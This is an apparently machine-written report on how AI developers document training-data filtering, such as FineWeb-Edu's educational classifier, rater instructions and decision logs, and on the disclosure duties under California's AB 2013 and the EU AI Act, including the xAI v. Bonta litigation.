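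Purpose and effect need separate fields because they can differ. The developers focused the prompt on material for schoolchildren so that Llama 3 would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers. They later measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a given kind of text better. On research papers from arXiv, perplexity was 32 for models trained on FineWeb and 23 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu. The filtered data therefore made models better at predicting academic writing, despite the purpose of the prompt. Hugging Face also warns that pages may score highly because they look academic.

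The same measurements are not removal rates, but they give the developer good reason to measure removal rates for dialects and forums, where removal may be unequal. With the educational filter, perplexity rose from 247 to 575 for tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 for a comparison set of tweets by White authors. Predictions became worse for both, and somewhat more so for African American English. Perplexity fell for Wikipedia articles on nutrition and rose for Reddit discussions, which suggests that the filter favours reference text on health over patients' conversations about it.

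The field that gives the reason for a filter should name the tests used to justify it. Compared with FineWeb, the filtered data raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A filter that selects school material is likely to help most on school-like tests. The developers say they chose a threshold of 3 as the best trade-off between such tests and others like HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Somebody who cares more about everyday scenes might prefer a lower threshold, and can have one because *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's online report, offers FineWeb-Edu in two sizes.

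Later users of a dataset depend on its original entry. *GneissWeb* records both thresholds. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, gives the rating model and the scale but omits the threshold and the prompt. It also says the classifier was trained on 450,000 ratings, as Hugging Face's documentation does, while the FineWeb paper says 410,000. If developers linked to one maintained entry, they would not each have to summarise the filter again, and such discrepancies would be easier to correct.

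The last field matters because the same label can later refer to a different filter. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu*, a later collection built with the same method, uses ratings from a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3, and covers 69 languages, so "educational" may mean something different in each collection. The company's collection page, *FineWeb-Edu*, lists updates to the dataset in July 2025 and to the classifier in November 2024, but users can't tell from the dates alone whether the contents changed.

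### Extra fields for post-training data

The ten fields still apply wherever the developer filters post-training data, but the developer should add four more to cover raters and written principles.

| Field | What to write | Who needs it most | Cost to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater instructions | The full text with its examples, in every version used | Researchers and the public | Almost nothing |
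| Rater selection | How the developer recruited raters, their countries, languages and relevant expertise, and their pay | Groups that may be missing, and labour advocates | Low if planned, but hard to reconstruct |
| Treatment of disagreement | The number of raters per item, how often they agreed, and what happened to split votes | Researchers and minority groups | Low if the developer kept individual ratings |
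| Written principles | The full text of any principles used to generate or grade answers, who wrote them, and which model applied them | Anyone who wants to judge the model's values | Low, apart from commercial secrecy |

Rater instructions often settle questions that an outsider would assume the raters had decided. For example, a developer may tell raters to prefer a refusal to a risky answer, or a polite answer to a blunt one. If the developer publishes only the ratings, readers may mistake a company policy for a popular preference.

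The way a developer handles disagreement among raters can remove a minority's view without anybody intending it. If 10% of raters belong to a certain group, each answer goes to three random raters and the majority wins, members of that group will form a majority on fewer than 3% of answers. They need support from other raters to decide the rest. A developer could instead average the ratings, keep the split in the data, or give more weight to raters from the group that a question concerns. Choosing a rule means deciding whose opinion should count, so the statement should give the rule and the share of items on which it changed the outcome.

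Some developers replace many human ratings with a model that grades answers against written principles. Publishing the principles is essential but not enough. A principle such as "choose the less offensive answer" leaves open who might be offended, and two models may apply it differently. The developer should also publish some graded examples and report how often human raters agreed with the model. The same applies when a model writes training examples from a set of principles.

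### Why reasons go missing

Seven of the ten filter fields record facts about the filter. The other three, on alternatives, reasons and objections, record how the developer came to choose it. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that disclosures usually lack this second kind of information.

The laws rest on the assumption that outsiders who know what is in a dataset can hold its developer to account. Orr replies that they would still learn little about why the developer included it, or how anyone could contest that choice. The reasons determine whose data goes in, whose interests the developer protects and who bears the harm, so more detailed lists of contents would not solve the problem. He gives the example of web crawlers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own, but outsiders don't know the rules for finding pages and ordering their collection.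 Research on crawlers shows that such rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions.

Orr's argument is strongest for people who want to change a decision. It is weaker for an author who only wants to know whether a developer used her book, because she needs to know what the data contains and may not care why it was chosen. The laws also cover some reasons. California's required topics, listed in Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, include the intended purpose of any cleaning. But a developer can answer "to improve quality" without explaining why it chose one definition of quality over another.

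Documentation written afterwards may not fill this gap. Orr cites research that describes dataset creation as iterative and ad hoc, with early decisions affecting many later ones. According to that research, existing documentation practices turn this process into a clean, linear narrative. Readers then cannot see that the developers might have decided otherwise. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) summarises a related study of documentation for image datasets. The makers of those datasets tended to present their work as neutral instead of disclosing their position and worldview.

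The FineWeb paper partly supports this account. The developers acknowledge that removing duplicates across all crawls did not help as they had expected. They also explain why the rating prompt focused on material for schoolchildren and why it used an additive scale, which let Llama 3 rate each condition in turn. But they give no results for the other prompt formats they tried, so a reader cannot tell how much better this one was. A team can reconstruct its experiments months later from the files that training runs leave behind, but it has no such record of its conversations about what "educational" should mean unless somebody writes them down.

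### Keeping a decision log

A decision log is a dated record that a team keeps while it works, with a short entry for each value choice. Each entry lists the question, the options, the evidence available at the time, the decision, who made it and who disagreed. If the team changes its mind, it adds a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged. The team can then base the published statement on reasons it recorded before it knew how the model would turn out.

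An imaginary entry on the educational filter might record that an engineer proposed raising the threshold from 2 to 3 because test scores improved. A colleague objected that personal accounts of illness would mostly fall below 3. The team read 200 such pages, agreed that many were valuable, and raised the threshold anyway because it planned to add medical text from another source. Such an entry takes perhaps ten minutes to write, and it lets a patients' group ask whether the team ever added the medical text, which nobody would know to ask after reading only "we chose a threshold of 3".

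Drafting early also saves time and preserves information. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, advise makers to begin the statement before they collect any data and to revise it often. They warn that documentation takes more time and resources after publication, when people have forgotten the reasons for their decisions. Some information, such as the demographics of raters, may be impossible to recover.

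Archives offer a longer-established model. Archivists must constantly decide what to keep, and Bhardwaj and colleagues describe how they document this work with an appraisal policy that guides their decisions and a schedule for reappraising what they hold. A developer could borrow both ideas by writing down its general rules for removing text and giving each log entry a review date. The comparison has limits, because an archivist can consider individual collections while a web filter processes billions of pages. But the developer makes only a few dozen decisions about the filter itself, and it can record those.

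### Burden and invented reasons

Some critics argue that disclosure duties would overwhelm small developers. Perault writes in *AI Model Facts* that many proposed mandates offer users minimal benefit and would make it harder for start-ups to compete with larger platforms. The essay's publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups and so has an interest in lighter rules. The concern is still reasonable, since a company with five engineers can't assign one to documentation full time.

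Early evidence from Europe, however, suggests that at least some small teams can manage the work. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that by March 2026 only four providers had published the summary required by the EU's AI Act, all for small or open-source models. This also suggests that size does not explain why large providers have not published theirs. But four willing providers are weak evidence about the average start-up, and the EU does not require them to keep a decision log.

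Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, remarks to a US advisory committee, says that providing datasheets, measurements and access to data is a small burden for most developers, especially larger companies, but that a universal requirement would be hard to apply to open, collaborative projects. As a minimum for everyone, it proposes listing the datasets with their sizes and purposes, and where the data came from and under what conditions. Hugging Face hosts open datasets and so benefits from a norm of openness, but its proposal is a sensible starting point for a small team. The team could link to existing entries for any dataset it reuses, and complete all ten fields only for filters that it designed itself or that remove a large share of the data.

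Invented reasons are harder to prevent. Staff who expect outsiders to read the log may write for lawyers and journalists, or settle difficult questions in unrecorded calls. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits already give developers an incentive to be opaque about their data, and a frank log could become evidence in court. A date proves when somebody wrote an entry, but a developer can still write a false reason on the day of the decision.

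The developer can reduce the risk by publishing a summary and showing the full log only to auditors, so that staff can write more freely. It can also require the main entry before the final test results arrive, which makes it harder to fit the reason to the outcome. It should accept unimpressive answers too. McMillan-Major and Bender ask makers to state when information is unknown or unavailable. By the same rule, "we used the default setting and did not discuss it" is a good entry, because it shows outsiders a decision that nobody has yet defended.

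### Comparison with existing guides

The data statements guide is the published document most similar to the field list. Its third version has 17 elements, including a curation rationale, source datasets, language varieties, the demographics of language users and annotators, preprocessing, limitations and maintenance. It covers a whole dataset, while the ten fields cover one filter at a time. A developer could report thresholds, removal rates and objections under the guide's headings for preprocessing and curation rationale, but no heading mentions them.

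The guide gives better advice on the people behind the text. It recommends that dataset makers consult communities early about suitable demographic categories, avoid descriptions that speakers might find diminishing, and publish the documentation in the languages of the dataset. Much of this works better for a collection with known contributors than for a web crawl with billions of anonymous authors. The developer of a web-scale dataset can use the guide for the dataset as a whole, state which demographic information is missing, and attach an entry for each filter.

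Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a rubric for evaluating how well documentation covers a dataset's contents and design decisions, using criteria from libraries, archives and data curation. They applied it to 25 datasets from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that machine learning researchers struggle to apply standard curation principles.

Some of the difficulty came from the rubric itself. Machine learning researchers and archivists use some of the same terms differently. In machine learning, "data curation" often means little more than collection, while archivists use it for the care of data over its whole life. The criteria also left much room for interpretation. The researchers found it hard to limit how much curation expertise a reviewer needed and to decide how much documentation a dataset's makers should be responsible for.

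The ten fields could run into the same problems. "Known errors", for instance, could mean software faults to an engineer and unfair removals to a community group. A template should therefore define each term, include a completed example, and say how far back a developer must trace inherited data. McMillan-Major and Bender also suggest a simple test in which someone from outside the project interviews a team member, using each element as a question. If the outsider still can't explain why the filter would remove a particular page, the entry needs more work.

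## What the law requires and what developers may withhold

A developer can comply with both of the main disclosure laws and still leave most of the ten fields blank. California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether they cleaned their data and for what purpose. The public summary required by Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act covers data sources in some detail but includes very little about filtering. Developers therefore decide how much else to publish, and some of their reasons for secrecy are better than others.

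### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems that became available to Californians from 2022 onwards. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* lists three exemptions: systems solely for cybersecurity, systems solely for operating aircraft, and national security systems that only federal bodies can use. Developers of all other covered systems must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the twelve topics the summary must address.

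| Topic in AB 2013 | What an answer could reveal about curation |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Which collections the developer preferred |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Why the developer wanted them, in general terms |
| 3. Number of data points, which may be in ranges | Little, unless the developer also gives the number before filtering |
| 4. Types of data points | The broad kinds of content |
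| 5. Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Whether the developer avoided protected works |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Whether contracts influenced the selection |
| 7. Whether the data includes personal information | Whether any privacy filter left some behind |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Little |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and the intended purpose | That filters exist, and what the developer wanted from them |
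| 10. When the data was collected | Which years are missing |
| 11. When the developer first used each dataset | Whether it added some data late |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Whether a model wrote part of the data |

Only the ninth topic deals directly with filtering. A developer could satisfy it by writing that they "removed low-quality text to make the model's answers more reliable", but the imaginary patient couldn't learn from that how likely her forum post was to pass the filter. The list doesn't include criteria, thresholds, removal rates or rejected alternatives.

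The ninth topic also covers only changes made "by the developer". On a literal reading, a company that trains on C4 would not have to disclose the word list that C4's builders already applied. It is unclear whether weighting counts as a modification, because repeating the best pages, as the Olmo team did, doesn't alter any document.

The second topic comes closest to requiring developers to give reasons. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is challenging the law in court and complains that this topic is unclear. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asks whether it must reveal how it values individual datasets or may state only that they make its models more effective. The wording of the statute would support either reading, and a developer that wants to reveal little will choose the general statement.

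The statute is ambiguous about which datasets a summary must cover. It refers to data used to "train" a system in one place and to data used in its "development" in another. xAI points out that developers may use far more datasets during development than they train on. If the broader meaning prevailed, a summary might have to include datasets that the developer tested and rejected. Readers could then compare these with the ones it kept, which would make the law more useful for judging curation. The judge in xAI's case left the question open until he has more evidence about the legislature's intent and how the industry uses the terms.

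### The EU template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the EU duty in detail. Providers of general-purpose models must complete the template even if their models are open source. It has three parts: general information, data sources and data processing. Under the AI Act's recitals, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed".

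In the first part, providers choose one of three size bands for each kind of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. FineWeb-Edu's two quality thresholds produce datasets of different sizes, but both fall within this band, so the choice of threshold would not change the answer. The middle band for images runs from 1 million to 1 billion, and for audio and video from 10,000 to 1 million hours. All the bands refer to the data after filtering, so readers can't use them to calculate what share was removed.

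Providers must also describe the languages in the data. They need to describe its regional or demographic characteristics only if that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to report.

The second part divides the sources into seven categories.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one and a link to it, and a general description of the others |
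| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and whether it was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider crawled | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services |
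| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Other sources | A narrative description, for example of data that people labelled |

A public dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3% of the public data of that kind that the provider used. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

The list of domain names could help an outsider see whether patients' forums were an important source, but it covers only pages that the provider crawled or paid someone to crawl. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a provider that takes all its web pages from that archive can apparently name it and list no domains.

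In one required field, a provider that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its "general approach" to selecting that part. A provider that kept a tenth of Common Crawl, for example, should at least mention its filter. "English pages, filtered for quality" would probably be enough, because the European Commission states that the template protects the details of how providers curate their data.

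The third part, on data processing, requires providers to explain how they respected website owners and authors who opted out of text and data mining, and to describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. The instructions mention blocklists, keywords and classifiers as possible measures, but they expressly exclude "data selection practices", such as filtering to make a model more capable. A toxicity filter therefore belongs in this part only to the extent that it targets illegal material. Providers would not have to report removing a sex education page, because such a page is lawful.

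Models that rate documents for quality also fall outside the template's section on synthetic data, because that section excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data. If a model rewrites pages and the provider trains on the results, the provider would probably have to name the model, but not publish the instructions given to the model.

The template therefore requires at most a few words on quality filtering and no reasons for it. This is hard to reconcile with two of its stated aims, which are to let companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and to let researchers evaluate the model's limitations. Both groups would need to know which dialects and topics the filters had reduced. The omission was deliberate, since the European Commission weighed these interests against trade secrets. The Commission may revise the template in light of experience. Until then, developers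 can put their full filter entries in the optional comment boxes.

### Enforcement

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

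The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 29 August according to Mondaq and 24 August according to other accounts. One set concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. These companies must now provide detailed summaries and explain how they comply with copyright rules.

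The requests were binding. Requests to model providers rest on Article 91 of the Act, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer. EU law also has "simple" requests, which companies may decline to answer, but Mondaq describes these only for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot. A request doesn't prove that a company has broken the law. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market in August 2025, so a company with only older models may still be on time.

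Enforcement in California is less certain. AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, and according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), it would likely be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, at the Attorney General's discretion. That law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. A court can order the company to comply and, if a public prosecutor brings the case, impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

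This route has several limits. If a court counts one missing web page as one violation, the penalty is trivial for a large developer, so a prosecutor would have to persuade the court to count violations by user or by day. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, which would be hard for a patient who only wants to know how a filter treats writing about illness. The Attorney General's office also needs staff who can tell an adequate description of data processing from an empty one. Even with such staff, "high-level summary" is a loose standard, so a prosecutor might prefer to pursue developers that published nothing.

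### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Its motion claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague.

xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its cleaning methods are all trade secrets. They are valuable because competitors don't know them, and the company protects them with confidentiality agreements and restricted access. Its cleaning methods, for example, would show rivals which data it believes improves a model most. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, so xAI contends that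 forced publication destroys the property, and California offers no payment.

xAI's own motion reveals a weakness in the argument. The company told the court that the limited disclosure it had already posted gave away no secrets. It also accepted that a bare "yes" or "no" on whether it had cleaned its data would not take its property. Any harm therefore depends on California demanding more detail than the company has given.

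Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports, and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* adds that the judge said xAI could seek compensation later if the law did take its property. Compensation may be of little use to a developer with a real secret, because it can't make published information secret again.

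The central question about compelled speech is how strictly a court should examine the law. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that force someone to convey particular content, and few such laws survive it. They are more lenient with commercial speech, which is roughly speech that informs people about a product or transaction. xAI relied on an earlier decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies. xAI also claimed that California was trying to influence the output of xAI's models by exposing "biased" data.

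Judge Bernal held that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data so that she can judge its reliability, and he did not consider this political. The complaint about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from any legislator, and it does not appear in the statute.

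He then applied the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires the state to show that a law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. xAI had argued that consumers care about how a model performs and that only competitors would use the summaries. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could use them, but he accepted that further evidence might show they have little value. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning.

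The vagueness claim also failed at this stage. xAI objected that the statute doesn't define "dataset" and that a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages. The judge replied that the statute follows "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

He denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. Some reports give 5 March, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) appeared on the evening of the 4th. The order left the law in force without finally deciding whether it is constitutional.

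xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California's brief calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares them to an ingredient label. It asks the court to apply a more lenient test, from the *Zauderer* case, which covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. Judge Bernal had been inclined to think that AB 2013 met that description, but he doubted that the test applied so far from its origin in misleading advertising.

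Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November 2026. Questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the result. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

### Could a law require developers to disclose value judgements?

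The Ninth Circuit had drawn a relevant distinction nine days before the hearing, in a case about two Californian laws on climate disclosure. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are factual data relevant to investors. It found that requiring companies to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which it considered too remote from a company's own business, probably violates the First Amendment. It reached the same conclusion about climate-related financial risks, because reporting them would require predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgements.

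Most of the ten fields proposed for a filter entry resemble a company's report of its own emissions, because they record facts about what the developer did, such as the wording of a criterion, the threshold, the removal rate for a dialect and the date of a change. A duty to explain why lawful text is "harmful", or to predict how a filter will affect minorities, would be closer to the climate risk reports. The Ninth Circuit's earlier ruling on content moderation supports this distinction, because asking a developer to explain what it treats as toxic is much like asking a platform to explain what it removes.

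A developer's stated reason for a choice can be a factual report or an opinion. "We chose a threshold of 3 because it gave the best average test score" reports a past decision, which an auditor could check against the developer's records, while "a threshold of 3 strikes a fair balance" is an opinion. A legislature could therefore require developers to publish the reason they recorded at the time, without requiring them to defend it or adopt the state's view of fairness. This requirement might survive a legal challenge, but a developer could argue that even a true account of its motives reveals its opinions. AB 2013 already comes close to this by requiring developers to state the "intended purpose" of data cleaning.

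When a developer uses a dataset that someone else filtered, a law would be safer if it asked the developer to name the dataset and pass on whatever its makers had published. Otherwise, a company could compare a duty to report on C4's word list to the duty to report suppliers' emissions, although the comparison is imperfect because the filtered text becomes part of the developer's own product.

The purpose of a future law would also matter. Because the text of AB 2013 doesn't mention bias, Judge Bernal could reject the claim that California was targeting viewpoints. A law requiring developers to report the political balance of their data would be harder to defend on that ground, even if the figures were purely factual.

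A further appeal could change all of this. One of the three judges in the climate case would have blocked the emissions reports too, reasoning that disclosures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. If a higher court accepted that argument, AB 2013 would be vulnerable as well. These limits apply only in the United States. In the EU, the main obstacle is the wording of Article 53, which requires a summary of the "content" used for training. Requiring developers to explain their filtering might therefore need new legislation.

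### Good and bad reasons for withholding

Since neither law settles most of these questions, a developer should decide separately whether to disclose each piece of information. xAI's experience in court suggests that a general appeal to trade secrets is not enough. The table gives a starting point.

| Curation information | Main concern | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and domain names | Copyright suits, and trade secrets for unusual sources | Publish the main sources and show the full list to a regulator or auditor |
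| Proportions and repetition of each source | Trade secrets | Publish ranges and show exact figures to an auditor |
| Rating prompts and reference sets | Trade secrets if the developer designed them | Publish a description, with the full version after a delay |
| Thresholds | Slight | Publish |
| Removal rates by language, dialect and topic | Criticism, which is no ground for secrecy | Publish |
| General word lists and toxicity classifiers | Slight, especially for public tools | Publish |
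| Filters for abuse material or dangerous knowledge | Security | Publish the purpose and the loss of harmless text, and show details to a regulator |
| Sample pages near the threshold | Privacy | Paraphrase them in public and show originals to an auditor |
| Details of raters | Privacy | Publish ranges |
| Reasons and objections | Lawsuits and pressure on staff | Publish a summary and show the full log to an auditor |

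Under California's definition, a trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have tried to keep it secret. A word list that anyone can download doesn't qualify. A custom rating prompt may qualify, because the developer may have paid for many experiments to find it, and a rival who reads it avoids that cost. A removal rate for a dialect is less likely to qualify, because it gives a rival little help in building a better model. A threshold also reveals little if the classifier behind it stays secret.

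Several facts that are harmless alone may together reveal a developer's recipe, so assessing each item separately can understate the risk of disclosure. xAI cites a ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. A developer could protect the combination by withholding the order and exact settings of its filters while still naming each filter and publishing its effects. Delayed publication is also reasonable because competitors have less to gain from the recipe for an old model, although xAI complained that AB 2013 covers models that few people still use.

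Privacy is a good reason to withhold text and personal details, but seldom a reason to withhold a selection rule. If a filter entry's sample pages include the patient's forum post, publishing it would show what she wrote to many people who would never have found it otherwise. The developer could paraphrase the post and still explain which features lowered its score. If only two raters came from a particular country, a table of raters by country, age and profession might identify them, so the developer should merge the smallest groups.

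Developers have the strongest security reason to withhold a filter's entries when publishing them would help someone do harm. A list of sites that host child abuse material would help people find them, and the exact rules of a spam filter would help spammers write pages that pass it. The developer can still disclose what subjects such a filter covers and how much harmless text it removed, without publishing its search terms. General toxicity filters rarely need this protection, because much of what they remove is lawful text that people can easily find elsewhere.

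Exposure to copyright suits is a weaker reason for withholding information, though it may be the strongest motive. One express purpose of the EU summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so a provider can't leave out required information to prevent them from suing. A full list of works goes beyond the legal minimum, and publishing one may be expensive and invite claims. Popular AI explains that under AB 2013, an illustrator may find only a dataset's name and the period when it was collected. Copyright also has little to do with most filters. Disclosing a rule that strips copyright notices from pages could give plaintiffs damaging evidence, but disclosing the removal rate for patients' stories would not.

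A training source withheld from the public can still come up in court. The Law360 article *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports on a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge called it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only these. An implausibly short list may hurt a developer's credibility more than openly refusing to publish a longer one.

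### Choosing an audience

Full publication is the only option that lets everyone affected by a filter examine it, including people the developer never thought of. It also cannot be undone, so it best suits facts with low commercial value and wide public interest, such as removal rates.

Ranges keep exact figures confidential, but they have to be narrow enough to be useful. The EU's middle band for text is so wide that a developer can comply with the law by reporting it and still tell readers almost nothing. If a range conceals a difference that would change a reader's judgement, the developer should narrow it.

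A regulator can receive information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. The AI Office can already demand documents from model providers. AB 2013 has no channel for confidential disclosure, and xAI reasonably objects that developers cannot mark any information as confidential. A law with such a channel could require more detail about filters and reduce disputes over trade secrets, but the public would have to trust the regulator to understand the material and act on it.

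A vetted auditor can examine a developer's secrets under a confidentiality agreement and publish conclusions. Protective orders in copyright cases work similarly, letting the opposing side's lawyers study training data without releasing it. xAI cites one of these orders, from a case against OpenAI, as proof that such data deserves protection, but the order also shows that outsiders can examine valuable data without making it public. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays may be reluctant to criticise it, and the quality of any audit depends on the access the auditor receives.

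Whichever audience the developer chooses, the public statement should list what it leaves out. The EU template offers a limited precedent: providers of older models who cannot recover some information must state the gap and justify it. The same rule could apply to secrets. An entry might read, "We withhold the prompt that rates medical pages because we developed it through our own experiments. An outside auditor has read it. We will review this decision in January 2028." A patients' group would then know that the prompt exists and whom to ask about it.

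## How published statements measure up

Most large developers now publish something about their training data, but few explain how they filter it. A patients' group that wants to know how a developer handles writing about illness will learn almost nothing from OpenAI's California statement, a little more from the EU filing for the Swiss model Apertus, and a good deal from the paper, data and code behind Olmo 3.

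### A quick way to grade a filter

Checking all ten fields for every filter takes a long time. A reader in a hurry can instead pick the filter the developer describes best and grade three things about it, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Criterion | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | The kind of text the filter targets | A rough idea of how much it removes | A general aim, such as better quality |
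| 2 | The tool or rule itself | The overall share removed | Test results or an argument for this rule |
| 3 | Enough detail for an outsider to rerun it | Shares removed by language, dialect or topic | The alternatives rejected, and any objections |

The grade measures only how much the developer discloses, so a false statement can still score well.

### Short statements under California law

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI writes that it processes its data with "a variety of techniques" to improve the "performance and accuracy" of its models, but it names none of the techniques. The criterion and the effect therefore score 0, and the reason scores 1 because OpenAI gives only a general aim. OpenAI also says that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in the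 data, but it doesn't describe them. It says it uses data to help its systems understand "human language and the world", which would justify including almost any text.

Anthropic's Californian document is longer. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, describes it as more structured than OpenAI's. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, compares it with the OpenAI and xAI statements and finds it the most detailed of the three on many measures. He still found no specific information in it about how Anthropic processes its data. (The claim in his title rests on an AI-text detector, which cannot show whether anyone at Anthropic checked the text.)

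Comparing a company's statements can be more informative than reading one closely. According to Johnston, the Californian document says that Claude models learn from "billions of tokens". In its EU filing for Claude Opus 5, the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic ticked the box for more than 10 trillion. Both can be literally true, since 10 trillion is 10,000 billion, but someone who read only the first would badly underestimate the amount.

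Johnston also found no mention of scanned books in the Californian document, although Anthropic had hired someone in 2024 to obtain books for scanning. Anthropic does state, under "other sources" in the EU template, that part of its data "comes from acquired physical texts".

### Filings on the EU template

The number of EU filings has grown quickly since ADAPT Centre counted only four providers in March 2026. In July, Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* listed eleven models from seven providers, with none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries on 7 August, five days after enforcement began, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

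By early December, AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, including nine from Anthropic, five from Mistral and two from xAI. In August MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published their own. The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but have none, 14 of them from Google. The lab calls this list preliminary, and some of those models may be variants that an existing summary covers. Part of the growth in the number of summaries found may reflect better searching, because there is no official registry and providers publish the summaries wherever they like.

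Anthropic's eight-page filing for Claude Opus 5 has only one sentence on removing content. Anthropic writes that it removes illegal material through measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Readers learn what kind of text the filter targets, but not which tools Anthropic used or how much they removed. Anthropic wrote "Not applicable" in the optional field for other information about data processing, where it could have described its quality filters.

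The filing does reveal one value choice. Anthropic says it deliberately included languages with fewer speakers, such as Basque and Breton. It doesn't say how much text it included in each language or how it decided the amount was enough.

For post-training, the filing mentions "preference data" but not who supplied the preferences or what instructions they had. Some instructions of this kind have leaked. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by the data-labelling company Surge AI, which listed websites that gig workers should use or avoid while helping to improve Claude's answers. The list was a curation criterion in plain language, but the public saw it only because the spreadsheet was mistakenly left in an open Google Drive folder, where it stayed until Business Insider flagged it.

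Other large developers give similarly little detail. xAI (2026) states that it trained Grok 4.5 on a "carefully designated data recipe" that included scientific text, legal documents, social media posts and source code, but it does not disclose the choices behind the recipe. In August, AI Accountability Lab noted that xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. It also criticised Microsoft for writing that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, because readers cannot tell whether Microsoft used it for the model in question.

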